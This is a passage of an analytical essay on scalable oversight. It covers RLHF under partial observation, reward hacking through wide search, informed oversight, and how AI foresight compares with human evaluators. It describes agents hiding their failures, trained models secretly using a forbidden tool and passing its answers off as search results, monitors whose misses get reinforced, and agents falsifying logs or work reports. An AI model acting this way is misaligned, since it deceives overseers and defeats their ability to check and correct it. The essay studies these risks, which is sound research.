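Standard RLHF causes part of the problem by treating the evaluator as if they had seen everything. If the developers knew the belief $B$ exactly, they could instead read each choice as a judgement about what the evaluator thought had happened. For example, if people praised the robot hand because they thought it had grasped the ball, developers could reward grasping and stop rewarding a hand that is only in front of the ball.

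This correction can fail even with unlimited data. In the installation example, the developers learn that a silent log is worth 1 and know that the evaluator takes silence for success with probability 0.6. If $x$ is the value of a clean success and $y$ the value of a hidden error, all they have is

$$0.6x + 0.4y = 1$$

The true values $x = 3$ and $y = -2$ satisfy this, but so do $x = -1$ and $y = 4$. An evaluator with the second set of values would like hidden errors and dislike successes, but would still make the same choices between logs.

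Lang and colleagues describe exactly what remains undetermined. Take some change $G'$ to the returns. It leaves all of the evaluator's choices the same if it averages to zero under their belief for every possible observation. It also has to be a change that rewards on individual states could produce, because returns are sums of such rewards. In the paper's notation, the *ambiguity* is the set of changes that pass both tests,

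$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$$

where $\mathbf{B}$ is the table of beliefs and $\boldsymbol{\Gamma}$ turns rewards on states into returns on runs. If the only such change is zero, the feedback determines the true return up to a constant.

The ambiguity can disappear because the same state may occur in several runs, and it must have the same reward in all of them. If feedback on another run, whose log is unmistakable, shows that a hidden error is worth −2, the equation above gives $x = 3$. In the NumPy example, runs that the evaluator can identify fix the value of stopping early, and feedback on the silent log then determines the value of a quiet success. In the CUDA example, a success looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, and nothing else separates the two, so feedback determines only their average value under the evaluator's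 belief. A reward model could therefore agree with every human choice and still give an enormous reward to successes with error messages switched off, teaching the agent to hide its failures.

Lang and colleagues tried the correction on these two examples with a simulated evaluator, in four settings. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while training that took the evaluator's belief into account found it in three. The failure was in a CUDA setting where ambiguity remained, and the agent kept hiding errors. The theory also predicted ambiguity in the other CUDA setting, and they attributed the success there to luck. The simulated evaluator was built to behave as the model assumes, so these experiments check the mathematics but provide no evidence about people.

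When there is no ambiguity, a small error in the belief $B$ leads to only a small error in the return, which the paper bounds. When there is ambiguity, the correction can make the policy worse. In one example, some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF does.

### Testing the assumptions

Because the theorem's conclusion is harsh, it matters how much of that conclusion comes from the assumptions. The most obviously unrealistic assumption is that the evaluator assigns probabilities to entire histories of a computer system, which nobody does. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces the histories with *features*, such as "the ball is in the hand" or "the proof is correct". The evaluator believes that each feature is present to some degree and likes or dislikes it to some degree. The score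 is the product of these two degrees, summed over all features.

Their version also covers people who see everything but can't judge it. Someone can read a whole mathematical proof and still be wrong about whether it is correct. The retry rule in the payment service, which the reviewer had on the screen, is a similar case. Here too, the ambiguity vanishes if the evaluator's beliefs, across everything they might be shown, vary enough to cover every combination of features that can really occur. If two features always go together in the evaluator's mind but not in the world, feedback can't determine the value of each.

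Developers don't have a list of the features people use, so Lang and Forré suggest a looser model that only has to be rich enough to represent the true one. They propose building this model from the internal representations of a large AI model. They have not tested the proposal experimentally, and nobody yet has the belief model that the correction needs.

Another assumption is that people choose rationally, apart from noise that depends only on the gap in value between the options. Lang and colleagues admit that this is false but call it optimistic, because they expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a reason to agree, which is that people have limited attention. A choice near fifty-fifty can mean that two answers are about equally good or that a large difference between them is hard to notice, and the standard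 reward model treats both cases as a small gap in value.

Differences that are unequally easy to see can reverse a ranking even if most people choose correctly in every comparison. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C, but only the difference between B and C is easy to see. Over 100 comparisons of each pair, A beats B 52 times, A beats C 52 times, and B beats C 62 times. With equal numbers of comparisons, the standard model ranks answers by total wins, so it puts B, with 110 wins, above A, with 104. Xing proves that no method can fully separate value from attention using the choices alone. Xing also found a related inconsistency in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. The votes contained cycles, larger than chance would explain, that no single score per model can reproduce.

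The evaluator in the theorem also doesn't know the agent's policy. If they knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$ and the problem would disappear. In the installation example, such an evaluator would know that the agent always discards errors and that a silent log means success half the time. They would value the log at 0.5, which is the policy's true value. Real evaluators can get closer to this by learning an agent's habits, but training changes those habits while the evaluators are learning them.

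The theorem assumes that observations depend only on the state of the world, and this is the assumption most likely to make it understate the problem. An agent that manages someone's savings could tell them the savings are growing when they aren't. Lang and colleagues mention this case but leave it out. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) includes it by modeling a game between a person and an AI assistant in which the assistant's actions affect what the person observes.

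Evaluators of coding agents normally see only part of the work, because they often read a summary that the agent wrote. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) reviews earlier research that found agents claiming actions they hadn't performed and overstating how much they had tested. Even when the task succeeds, the report may misdescribe what the agent saw or made. One recommendation from that research is to tie each status report to the commands the agent ran and to checks on the state of the machine, which would make what the evaluator sees depend on that state again.

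### What happened in training

The theorem concerns an ideal training process, so we need evidence from real ones. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and others in which people with limited time or expertise judged answers and programs. Models trained on such feedback led these people to think the work was better than it was.

Li and colleagues ran a more controlled test in 2026 with three small open models, one from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. In one task, the models answered questions by searching for information, but they also had access to a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. The reward didn't depend on which tool they used. The models used the forbidden tool in less than 1% of cases before training and in 99.7% to 100% afterwards. The share of questions they answered correctly by permitted means fell from between 16% and 33% to zero.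 In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, they also presented the forbidden lookups as ordinary search results.

Their paper describes this as a rise in deception to nearly 100% on all its tasks, but the figures support that only for the search task. In a role-playing test, where an agent with something to hide had to answer a user's questions, training raised the Gemma model's deception rate from 88% to 93%. The rate fell for both Qwen models, from 69% to 31% in the larger one. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies when the trained policy is truly worse than the reference. A reward based on partial observation can still teach some good behaviour along with the bad.

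Li and colleagues also tried letting the evaluator see more. They added a second AI model as a monitor, which read the full record of each run and reported deception, and a third to check the monitor's claims. With a fixed monitor that gave only verdicts, the two smaller models still used the forbidden tool in almost every case. If even one evasion gets past a fixed monitor, training reinforces it. When the monitor trained alongside the agent, all three models stopped using the forbidden tool and answered 38% to 47% of the questions by permitted means.

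That is a good result for hidden actions, which leave traces in the record. The monitor would help less with delayed consequences such as the double charges, because they aren't in the record yet.

Lang and colleagues suggest letting the evaluator question the agent about whatever the evaluator can't see. The evaluator could then ask an agent that had read about the bank's slow replies what would happen at the end of the month. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a limit on this idea. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about those three, but they have no measurement of sunshine. One agent might say what it believes about the sunshine, while another says whatever the developers would accept. If both give the same answers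 wherever the developers can check, even correct feedback on their behaviour can't distinguish them. So no training method that relies only on such feedback is certain to produce the honest agent, although one may do so in practice.

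## What an agent can know about its action that the evaluator does not

Questioning the agent helps only if the agent knows something the evaluator doesn't. The agent may have seen more than the evaluator or thought for longer. While doing the work, it may have learned things that the finished work doesn't show, or it may have picked its action from hundreds of options the evaluator never saw. Some of these advantages are much easier to remove than others.

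### Seeing more and thinking longer

A coding agent fixing the payment service may open 200 files, read the bank's documentation and run the program dozens of times. The reviewer gets the changed lines and a short summary. The reviewer could open the same files, but that might take days, and they might still miss the one sentence about slow replies at the end of the month.

Knowledge from training is harder for an evaluator to match. The agent may expect slow replies because it learned from thousands of engineers' reports about other banks, none of which are in the shop's files. Christiano gives the example of an AI that is supposed to paint original pictures. An evaluator can't tell from the picture alone whether it copies some obscure painting. If the agent looked at other art while it worked, the evaluator can check the record of what it looked at. But if the agent learned the painting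 during training, no such record exists, and Christiano thought evaluators would need new techniques to get the information out. Evaluators could study the training data themselves, but they might not learn everything from it that the agent did.

Learning from data doesn't always give an agent knowledge that its evaluator lacks. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to a set of points, is far easier than designing the line by hand. Yet Christiano thinks the fitted line probably contains no knowledge that the person using it doesn't already have.

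An agent may also have more time to think about its action than the evaluator does. Haynes's estimate for reviewing a patch allowed half an hour, and an agent may work on the same patch for much longer. Given the same files, the agent might work through what happens if the bank replies after one, three or four seconds, while the reviewer considers only whether the bank replies at all. Developers can give the evaluator more time. Christiano argued that an evaluation can take ten times as much work as the agent's own task if the evaluator scores fewer than one action in ten and training can succeed with that few scores. But extra time doesn't guarantee that the evaluator will think of the same things. Arbital points out that even a weaker agent may have thoughts while choosing its output that a smarter evaluator never has.

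### Making the action

The maker of a thing can easily know some facts about it that are very hard for a recipient to work out. For example, anyone can multiply 83 by 89 on paper and get 7,387. Someone given only 7,387 has to find the two primes by trying to divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and reaches 83 on the 23rd attempt.

For large numbers, finding the factors takes far more computation than checking them. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number from a set of factoring challenges. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives its two prime factors, which have 135 digits each. One begins with 6366 and ends with 919, and the other begins with 6472 and ends with 489. A reader with a calculator can check that 6366 × 6472 begins with 4120 and that 919 × 489 ends with 391, which match the first and last digits of RSA-896. A computer can do the whole multiplication in less than a millionth of a second. According to *Can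 AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, and finding the factors then took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to roughly 1,100 processors running for all ten days.

Factoring large numbers is hard with current methods, but nobody has proved that it must stay hard. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, recently found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit numbers, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has rejected rumours that an AI company has a practical fast method for large numbers, according to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026).

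Suppose an agent's task is to produce a 2,048-bit number with exactly two large prime factors. It picks two primes and multiplies them. The agent now knows the factors, while an evaluator with far more computing power doesn't. The agent has this advantage because it made the number and kept a record of how, which took no special intelligence.

In this case the agent can easily close the gap by giving the evaluator the factors, which are quick to check. Ordinary work has similar gaps. Suppose the agent chose the two-second limit in its retry rule after timing the bank's test system and finding that nine replies in ten came back within two seconds. The finished code contains only the number 2. The reviewer would have to think of repeating the measurements to learn that one reply in ten took longer, whereas the agent could have told them in one sentence.

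Disclosure fails when the agent knows something that would lead the evaluator to reject the work, as in Arbital's example of cat pictures with hidden messages. An agent that hid a message can keep quiet about it, and an honest agent has no way to prove that its picture doesn't contain one.

The evaluator could require the agent to make each picture in a way that is provably random, but the Arbital entry expresses doubt that this would help with very different problems. Watching the agent's reasoning would help with more kinds of problems, but the evaluator would have to understand how that reasoning works. The evaluator could also reward the agent for disclosing bad news. However, a comment under the entry warns that if the agent's total reward includes this reward for information, the agent will choose actions that give it a lot to disclose.

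### Choosing from many

Suppose an evaluator misjudges 1% of the actions that an agent could take, giving them top marks although they are worthless. If the agent submits an action at random, the evaluator misjudges it 1% of the time. Now let the agent try $n$ independent actions and submit the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of them is a misjudged action is

$$1 - 0.99^{n}$$

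For 500 actions this is 99.3%. Misjudged actions get the top marks, so the agent will almost certainly submit one.

Searching also finds better work, and a small calculation shows how the two effects combine. Let the scores of all possible actions be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Actions that score below 0.99 are worth exactly their score, and the 1% above that are the misjudged ones, worth nothing. The highest of $n$ such scores has the density $n x^{n-1}$, so the submitted action is worth on average

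$$\int_0^{0.99} x \cdot n x^{n-1}\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}\,0.99^{\,n+1}$$

| Actions tried | Chance that the agent submits a misjudged one | Average real value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.01 |

Trying ten actions and keeping the one the evaluator scores highest is much better than trying one, but trying 500 is disastrous, even though the evaluator's scores keep rising. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, the real value changes direction at most once as the search widens. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They compare the effect to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item was worth.

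The numbers depend heavily on how bad the misjudged actions are. If they were worth 0.9 instead of nothing, choosing from 500 attempts would give an average value of 0.90, and the evaluator's mistakes would do little harm. The numbers also depend on how independent the attempts are. An agent's attempts at one task tend to resemble each other, and if its 500 attempts were 20 ideas in different wording, the chance of including a misjudged one would fall to about 18%. But an agent that has learned what the evaluator tends to miss may not need 500 attempts to find a misjudged action.

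Real models show this rise and fall. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question and let a reward model pick the best. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the share of correct picks peaked at 79.3% and then dropped to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. The reward model had learned from typical answers, and a wide search finds unusual ones that it overrates. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward through behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it.

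Yu and colleagues then trained a second small network on ordinary answers and used its prediction errors to measure how unusual each new answer was. Lowering the scores of unusual answers kept accuracy on GSM8K at 81.1% with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy still fell to 11.0% when the reward model and the penalty were combined, but was 22.1% when answers were chosen by the penalty alone. The penalty suits errors that look unusual, but the retry rule in the payment service looks like thousands of others, so the penalty would probably miss it.

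An agent that has made several attempts at a task also knows how many it discarded. This can help an evaluator who sees only the passing fix judge whether it is sound. Suppose one unsound fix in a hundred passes the tests by luck, and sound fixes always pass. On an easy task, where half of the agent's attempts are sound, the agent needs about two attempts on average to get a passing fix, and 99% of passing fixes are sound. On a very hard task, where one attempt in a thousand is sound, it needs about ninety attempts, and only about 9% of passing fixes are sound.

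An agent can run the same search over arguments. Christiano worried about agents that find arguments the evaluator would never have come up with. An agent that drafts hundreds of explanations for a change and submits the most convincing one has selected partly for truth and partly for whatever else convinces the evaluator, and the evaluator can't tell how much each contributed.

### What it means for an agent to know

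An agent that submits the highest-scoring of 500 actions may not know that the evaluator misjudged that action. Saying the agent "knew" about the flaw could mean several things, which call for different remedies.

In the simplest sense, an agent knows a fact if it would state it when asked in the right way. In most cases, Sun and colleagues' agents knew about the flaws in their own code in this sense, at least after they had looked. It therefore makes sense for the evaluator to ask, although the agent may not answer honestly.

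A prediction can also shape what an agent does even if the agent can't put it into words. A nurse, for example, may move a patient up the queue without being able to say exactly why. An evaluator can test for such a prediction by changing the situation and seeing whether the agent's choice changes. The evaluator could give the agent the payment task twice, saying once that a reviewer will judge the code that afternoon and once that the code will be judged only after the shop has counted refunds for a month. If the agent writes the short rule for the reviewer and the careful one when refunds will be counted, a prediction about refunds is probably guiding its choice, whatever it says when asked.

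In the weakest sense, the agent knows something only in that training has left a trace in its habits. Reviewers liked short retry rules, so the agent now tends to write them. Someone who studied its habits could work out that the reviewers had overlooked slow banks, so the agent contains this information in some form. But the agent doesn't represent the possibility of a customer paying twice, and no question would get it to reveal that possibility.

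It seems best to include in the foresight gap only predictions that the agent could state or that shape its choices. This fits Arbital's condition for a good reward, which allows the evaluator to be wrong about many things as long as the agent can't tell which.

### From the gap to the reward

Suppose the short version of the payment change is worth 9 if nothing goes wrong, and the careful version is worth 8. Double charges would reduce the short version's value by 6. The reviewer thinks they have a 5% chance of happening, so they value the short version at 9 − 0.05 × 6 = 8.7. The agent has read the bank's documentation and puts the chance at 90%, which would make the short version worth 3.6. Training uses the reviewer's value, so it favors the short version. The reviewer would prefer the careful version only if they put the chance of double charges above one in six.

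The general argument has four steps:

1. The agent can predict that an action will do some harm.
2. The evaluator can't predict it.
3. The reward therefore doesn't reflect the harm.
4. Training therefore doesn't discourage the action, and may favour it.

Christiano discussed several of these points with other researchers in the comments on a post he wrote about designing rewards, and much of what follows comes from such exchanges.

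The argument starts with a harm that the agent can predict, because every action has some consequences that nobody can foresee. For example, the bank might redesign its system next year, or a customer might miss a train because of an error message. If unknown consequences were enough to condemn an evaluation, no evaluation would pass. If neither side can predict a harm, the agent can't choose an action because of it or despite it. How often real agents can predict harms that their evaluators can't is an empirical question.

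Christiano used the same observation against a popular remedy, giving low scores to whatever the evaluator doesn't understand. No action is understood completely, so evaluators would have to either reject everything or draw a line and justify it. They would also reject good work. Christiano's example is an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and supports it with physics that no human can follow. Anyone who refuses all such proposals gives up many things the AI could do for them and falls behind anyone who accepts them.

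The evaluator could ask the agent for an explanation and use it as a hint. This works well for the factors of a large number, which the evaluator can check by multiplying them. It works less well if the agent's evidence is a pattern spread over millions of training examples, which no short hint can convey. The evaluator also often needs the reasons against an action, which an agent seeking approval has little incentive to give. A second agent could supply them, as in proposals for AI systems to debate each other, but it is unclear whether the debate would bring out the truth.

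A subtler proposal in the exchange was that the evaluator should ask, "If I had come up with this idea myself, how much would I approve of it?" Evaluators sometimes approve their own bad ideas, but then the agent would be no worse than the person it replaces. Christiano replied that people who work out a sophisticated plan themselves understand why it works, unless they got lucky or ran a very powerful search. The search example lends his reply some support. Evaluators might misjudge their own ideas 1% of the time, but misjudge an idea that looks the same 99% of the time if it was picked as the best of 500, and they would answer the question the same way for both.

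The critic replied, reasonably, that people often do things because they worked before, without knowing why. Someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks might try various defences, find one that stops the alarms, and use it everywhere without realising that it only blinds the detector. Christiano had already conceded that relying on what worked in the past brings the risk back. So the danger comes from choosing actions by an imperfect measure, which people do too. An AI agent makes it worse mainly by searching much more widely than a person would.

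An evaluator built from the same model as the agent can reasonably be expected to share the agent's knowledge from training. Some proposals go further and train one network both to act and to answer people's questions about its actions, using the same data for both. But a fresh copy lacks what the agent learned during the run. It hasn't read the 200 files, doesn't know the factors and didn't see the 499 rejected attempts, unless somebody gives it the full record. The copy also may not use what it knows when it judges. The agents that could find a flaw in their own code had just written the code with the flaw in it. Christiano considered getting a model to use its knowledge in its answers the hard part, because it may rely on a fact to choose its actions without using it to answer questions. Finally, a copy is likely to share the agent's mistakes, so work that fools one may well fool the other.

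Even if the evaluator usually misses the harm, the reward might still reflect it. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes to find some method that detects forbidden actions with a probability above zero, however small, and to make the penalty inversely proportional to that probability. The idea goes back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued that a punishment must be heavier the less certain it is. If a harmful shortcut gains the agent 1 point and the evaluator catches it with probability $\varepsilon$, the shortcut doesn't pay once the penalty $P$ satisfies

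$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 1 - \varepsilon P < 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad P > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With a detection rate of one in a thousand, the penalty has to be above 999.

This answers the third step, and it can work even for some delayed harms. A reviewer can't observe next month's double charges this afternoon, but could test one change in a thousand against a bank that takes four seconds to reply. The conditions are demanding, though. The evaluator must catch harmful work more often than they wrongly flag sound work, or the penalty won't discourage harmful work more than sound work. The agent must also receive the penalty during training. If it takes the shortcut 500 times, there is a 61% chance that the evaluator never catches it, and until it is caught, training only rewards the shortcut. An agent that can reason about the rule might be deterred without being caught,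 but one that learns only by trial and error won't be.

If the reward ignores the harm, training favours the harmful version of a change whenever that version is shorter, quicker to write or easier to read, as in the payment case. This connects the argument to deceptive inflation.

One critic doubted that training would keep a harmful agent for long. The critic considered an agent that searches for plans that serve a malicious aim and also look good to the evaluator. A similar agent that cares a little more about looking good and a little less about the malicious aim would score slightly higher, so continued training should move towards it and eventually remove the malice. The commenter who had proposed the example agreed in theory but answered that reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to reach the best-scoring agent. A simpler reply is that the critic's argument applies only to harm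 that lowers the agent's reward. Double charges do not lower its reward and are a side effect of the shorter code, so further training would not select against them.

A deeper objection is that the agent may not be the one that finds the flaw. Suppose an agent's reasoning about some unrelated topic triggers an error in the evaluator's judgement and gets a very high score. Training strengthens that reasoning, and after many rounds the agent exploits the error reliably without ever having thought about fooling anybody. An evaluator who reads the agent's reasoning would find no sign of a plot, because the training process found the error. This also makes the argument's first step unnecessary. If developers train on 31,000 prompts, as InstructGPT's did in its last stage, and evaluators or the reward model overrate 1% of the answers, then about 310 answers will be rewarded too highly, even if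 the agent writes only one answer per prompt and foresees nothing.

Another researcher suggested looking for the flaw in the history of training. Developers can save versions of the agent as it learns, find the last one that an evaluator can still judge properly, and retrain from there in a way that avoids the problem. If the problem stays in every later version once it has appeared, they can search by testing the middle version and halving the range each time, so ten checks are enough for a thousand versions. The plan depends on training that changes the agent gradually, so that some earlier version is always close enough to help judge the next. The critic wasn't convinced that future methods will be so smooth, since people can sometimes see where a series of small improvements is heading and jump straight to the end. The plan also needs an evaluator who can recognise the problem in at least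 one version. If the reviewers overlook slow banks throughout, every version of the payment agent will pass.

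## How far ahead AI systems and people can see

A foresight gap between an AI agent and its reviewer can exist only if at least one of them can foresee the consequence. An agent that has just written the retry rule may realise that a slow bank would lead to double charges, but it may be no better than the reviewer at predicting how the shop's customers will behave a year from now. So the size of the gap may depend on how far in the future the consequence is.

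### The case for a short horizon

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman gave reasons to expect the gap between AI and human foresight to narrow the further ahead they look. They were responding to the fear that an AI could take control from people by out-planning them. They accepted that future AI would process information far better than any human, and asked where this would help.

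Barak and Edelman distinguished work that people can judge on its merits soon after it is finished, such as a program, a bridge design or a scientific paper, from work that nobody can judge with confidence until it has been carried out, such as a company's ten-year strategy. They expected AI to excel at the first kind and to have little advantage in the second, so an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. The main consequences of the second kind of work are delayed.

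Their reason is that the world is noisy and the noise builds up. In weather forecasting, a detailed computer model beats a rule of thumb by a wide margin over the next few days. Further out, neither predicts much better than the seasonal average.

A simple model shows how fast an advantage can vanish. Suppose that each day the temperature keeps a fraction $\varphi$ of its distance from the seasonal average, and chance adds the rest. A perfect forecaster who knows today's temperature exactly can then explain this share of the variation $h$ days ahead:

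$$\varphi^{2h}$$

With $\varphi = 0.9$, the best possible forecast explains 81% of the variation for tomorrow, 23% for a week from now and 0.2% for a month from now. A forecast that uses only the seasonal average explains none of it, so these figures are also the most that better data and better thinking can add.

Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, advises concentrating on questions where effort helps, and skipping those that a rule of thumb can answer and those that nobody can. Barak and Edelman cited this advice and thought AI would have a similar "sweet spot" at a moderate distance into the future.

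They also cited Swedish army entrance tests, in which men who went on to run companies with 250 or more employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2. If processing information quickly were the key to long-term decisions, they argued, chief executives would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

The last argument was that delayed rewards make training difficult. If an agent is rewarded only after $H$ steps, and each step has a probability $p$ of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching any useful reward is $(1-p)^H$. With $p = 0.01$, this is 37% for 100 steps and about one in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. An agent learning chess can return to an earlier position and try another move, but an agent learning to run a real company can't return the company to an earlier state.

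### Replies to the case

In the discussion of the essay, Christiano agreed that AI would probably have its main advantage in short, well-defined tasks. But he thought the Swedish figures showed very little, because chief executives are still clearly above average, companies choose them imperfectly, and much of their performance comes from experience that entrance tests don't measure.

He also doubted that training on short tasks must limit how far ahead a model can see. Developers train language models to predict the next word, a very short task, and the models still gain a reasonable understanding of how the world develops over years. An agent could use that understanding when it writes a payment rule, even if its training episodes end when the tests pass.

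His more important reply was that a short horizon can be enough to do damage. An agent with a merely human grasp of the business might be far better than its evaluators at writing software, and software can hide trouble by altering logs or producing fake user reports. To succeed at this, the agent only has to predict what the evaluator will see this afternoon. (He added that if developers penalise such tricks whenever they discover them later, they may teach the agent to look further ahead.)

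One of the two essayists answered that a company would turn its long-term goals into short-term ones and judge each new feature by a metric it should improve, such as the speed of a website. This is sensible, but the retry rule would score well on such a metric. The obvious one is the number of customers who see an error, and the rule lowers it from the first day.

Another reader pointed out that an AI needs only one long-range plan that works, while the essay argues about long-range plans in general. This matters more for an agent that considers hundreds of actions, because even if most have unpredictable effects a year from now, it can pick one of the exceptions.

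Time is also an imperfect measure of foresight. The double charges are easy to predict even though they come weeks after the review. Nobody in July could have predicted the date of Microsoft's November outage, but a better test might have revealed the flaw behind it. The noise that Barak and Edelman describe limits forecasts of when a flaw will do harm and how much. It has much less effect on forecasts that a flaw will do harm under conditions that are bound to arise eventually.

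The essay and its critics both expect AI to do well at predicting an action's immediate consequences. Sun and colleagues' agents found most of the flaws in their own code when asked, which supports this expectation.

### Forecasting contests

The best evidence on forecasting events weeks or months away comes from contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions and are scored once the outcomes are known. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared AI bots with professional forecasters since 2024. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question.

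On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

$$100 \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}\right)$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. Zero means a tie.

| Round | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
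| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that if the professionals gave 60% to the event that happened, the bots typically gave about 49%. At −0.26, the bots gave 59.8%. If the two teams were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so the summer result isn't evidence that the professionals were better, though it doesn't rule that out. The spring result, based on 99 shared questions, was consistent with anything from a lead of nearly five points for the professionals to a lead of more than two for the bots.

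The best individuals are still human. When Wilson ranked everyone separately, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

The Metaculus Cup is open to the public as well as to bots. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reported that its bot came third in the spring. On 20 August a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. When the Cup ended in September, AI systems had taken the first two. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, reached a similar result on a separate test. (Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.)

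Few evaluators are superforecasters. The person who approves a code change or rates a business plan is usually an engineer or a paid rater with limited time. In the spring round, Metaculus gave its professionals three days for each question and its bots an hour and a half. An agent that can match professionals under those conditions can probably predict many consequences of a plan better than an evaluator who has half an hour to approve it. The evaluator could also consult a forecasting bot, but would first have to think of which consequences to ask about.

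### Where the contests stop

One limit on what the contests can tell us about agents is that they don't test long-range prediction. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that Metaculus asks only short-term questions, and added that language models had not equalled the company's superforecasters in its client work, though the sample was small. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to be sceptical, but the spring questions did all resolve within about five months. A bot that does well at predicting how many cars Tesla will deliver this quarter may have no edge on a question about 2030. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of an article in *The Economist*, raised the question of whether some limits to prediction apply to both people and AI.

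People with inside information may be able to forecast better than others even a year or more ahead. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders came closest, although they were slightly too optimistic. The leaders had inside information and were partly predicting their own companies' work, much as an agent predicts the results of its own action. This is weak evidence because the comparison covers only one field during an unusual boom.

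The kind of question also limits how well AI systems forecast. An evaluator wants to compare what will happen if the company approves the plan with what will happen if it doesn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay drawing on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, says that when the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts thought AI had improved since then but was still behind the best superforecasters.

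Even a good conditional forecast may not show an evaluator the effect of an action. Someone might correctly predict that companies which cut maintenance staff will have more breakdowns, but only because companies short of money tend both to cut staff and to have old machines. To find the effect of the cut, the forecaster has to hold constant the age of the machines and everything else that matters. With ten such factors, each with two possible values, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations to forecast. An AI could forecast them all at moderate expense, though no human team would. Alexander knows of at least one company trying something similar, but of no studies of how well it works.

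Such forecasts are hard to check because nobody can rerun real events. The institute is therefore testing forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

### Ninety days at a produce wholesaler

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built SMB Bench, a simulated business that researchers can replay identically. It tests how well an agent foresees the consequences of its own actions, which the forecasting contests do not test.

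The agent runs the buying desk of a wholesaler that sells 18 to 20 kinds of perishable produce to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers. Each run lasts a 90-day quarter. The agent starts a new conversation every morning, with only the business records and its own notebook to show what it did before. It can search the records, compare suppliers' prices and place orders. It can also switch on a standing rule that protects chosen customers by having the wholesaler cover any shortage in their orders with local produce, bought at about 2.5 times the usual wholesale price.

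Bad decisions cause damage slowly. If a shelf is empty, the shoppers who wanted the item leave unrecorded, so demand looks lower than it is. In some quarters, restaurants that receive less than they ordered also order less in later weeks. If the wholesaler's deliveries to a customer are 10% short for three weeks, it loses two-thirds of that customer's orders. Emergency purchases prevent this but use up the cash for the next regular order.

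Bansal and colleagues created six businesses and ran each under three conditions: a normal quarter, a quarter in which customers react to short deliveries, and one in which they react and the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from Day 21. Nothing on the opening day reveals which condition applies. Sixteen models attempted each of the 18 combinations of business and condition three times, and 859 of the 864 runs produced a valid score.

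For comparison, the researchers wrote three buyer programs that use no AI. One follows a fixed rule based on recent sales. Another follows a script of good wholesale practice, using only information that is also available to the models. The third is given complete information about the future.

| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Scripted expert | $10,795 |
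| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna (lowest of the 16) | −$8,667 |

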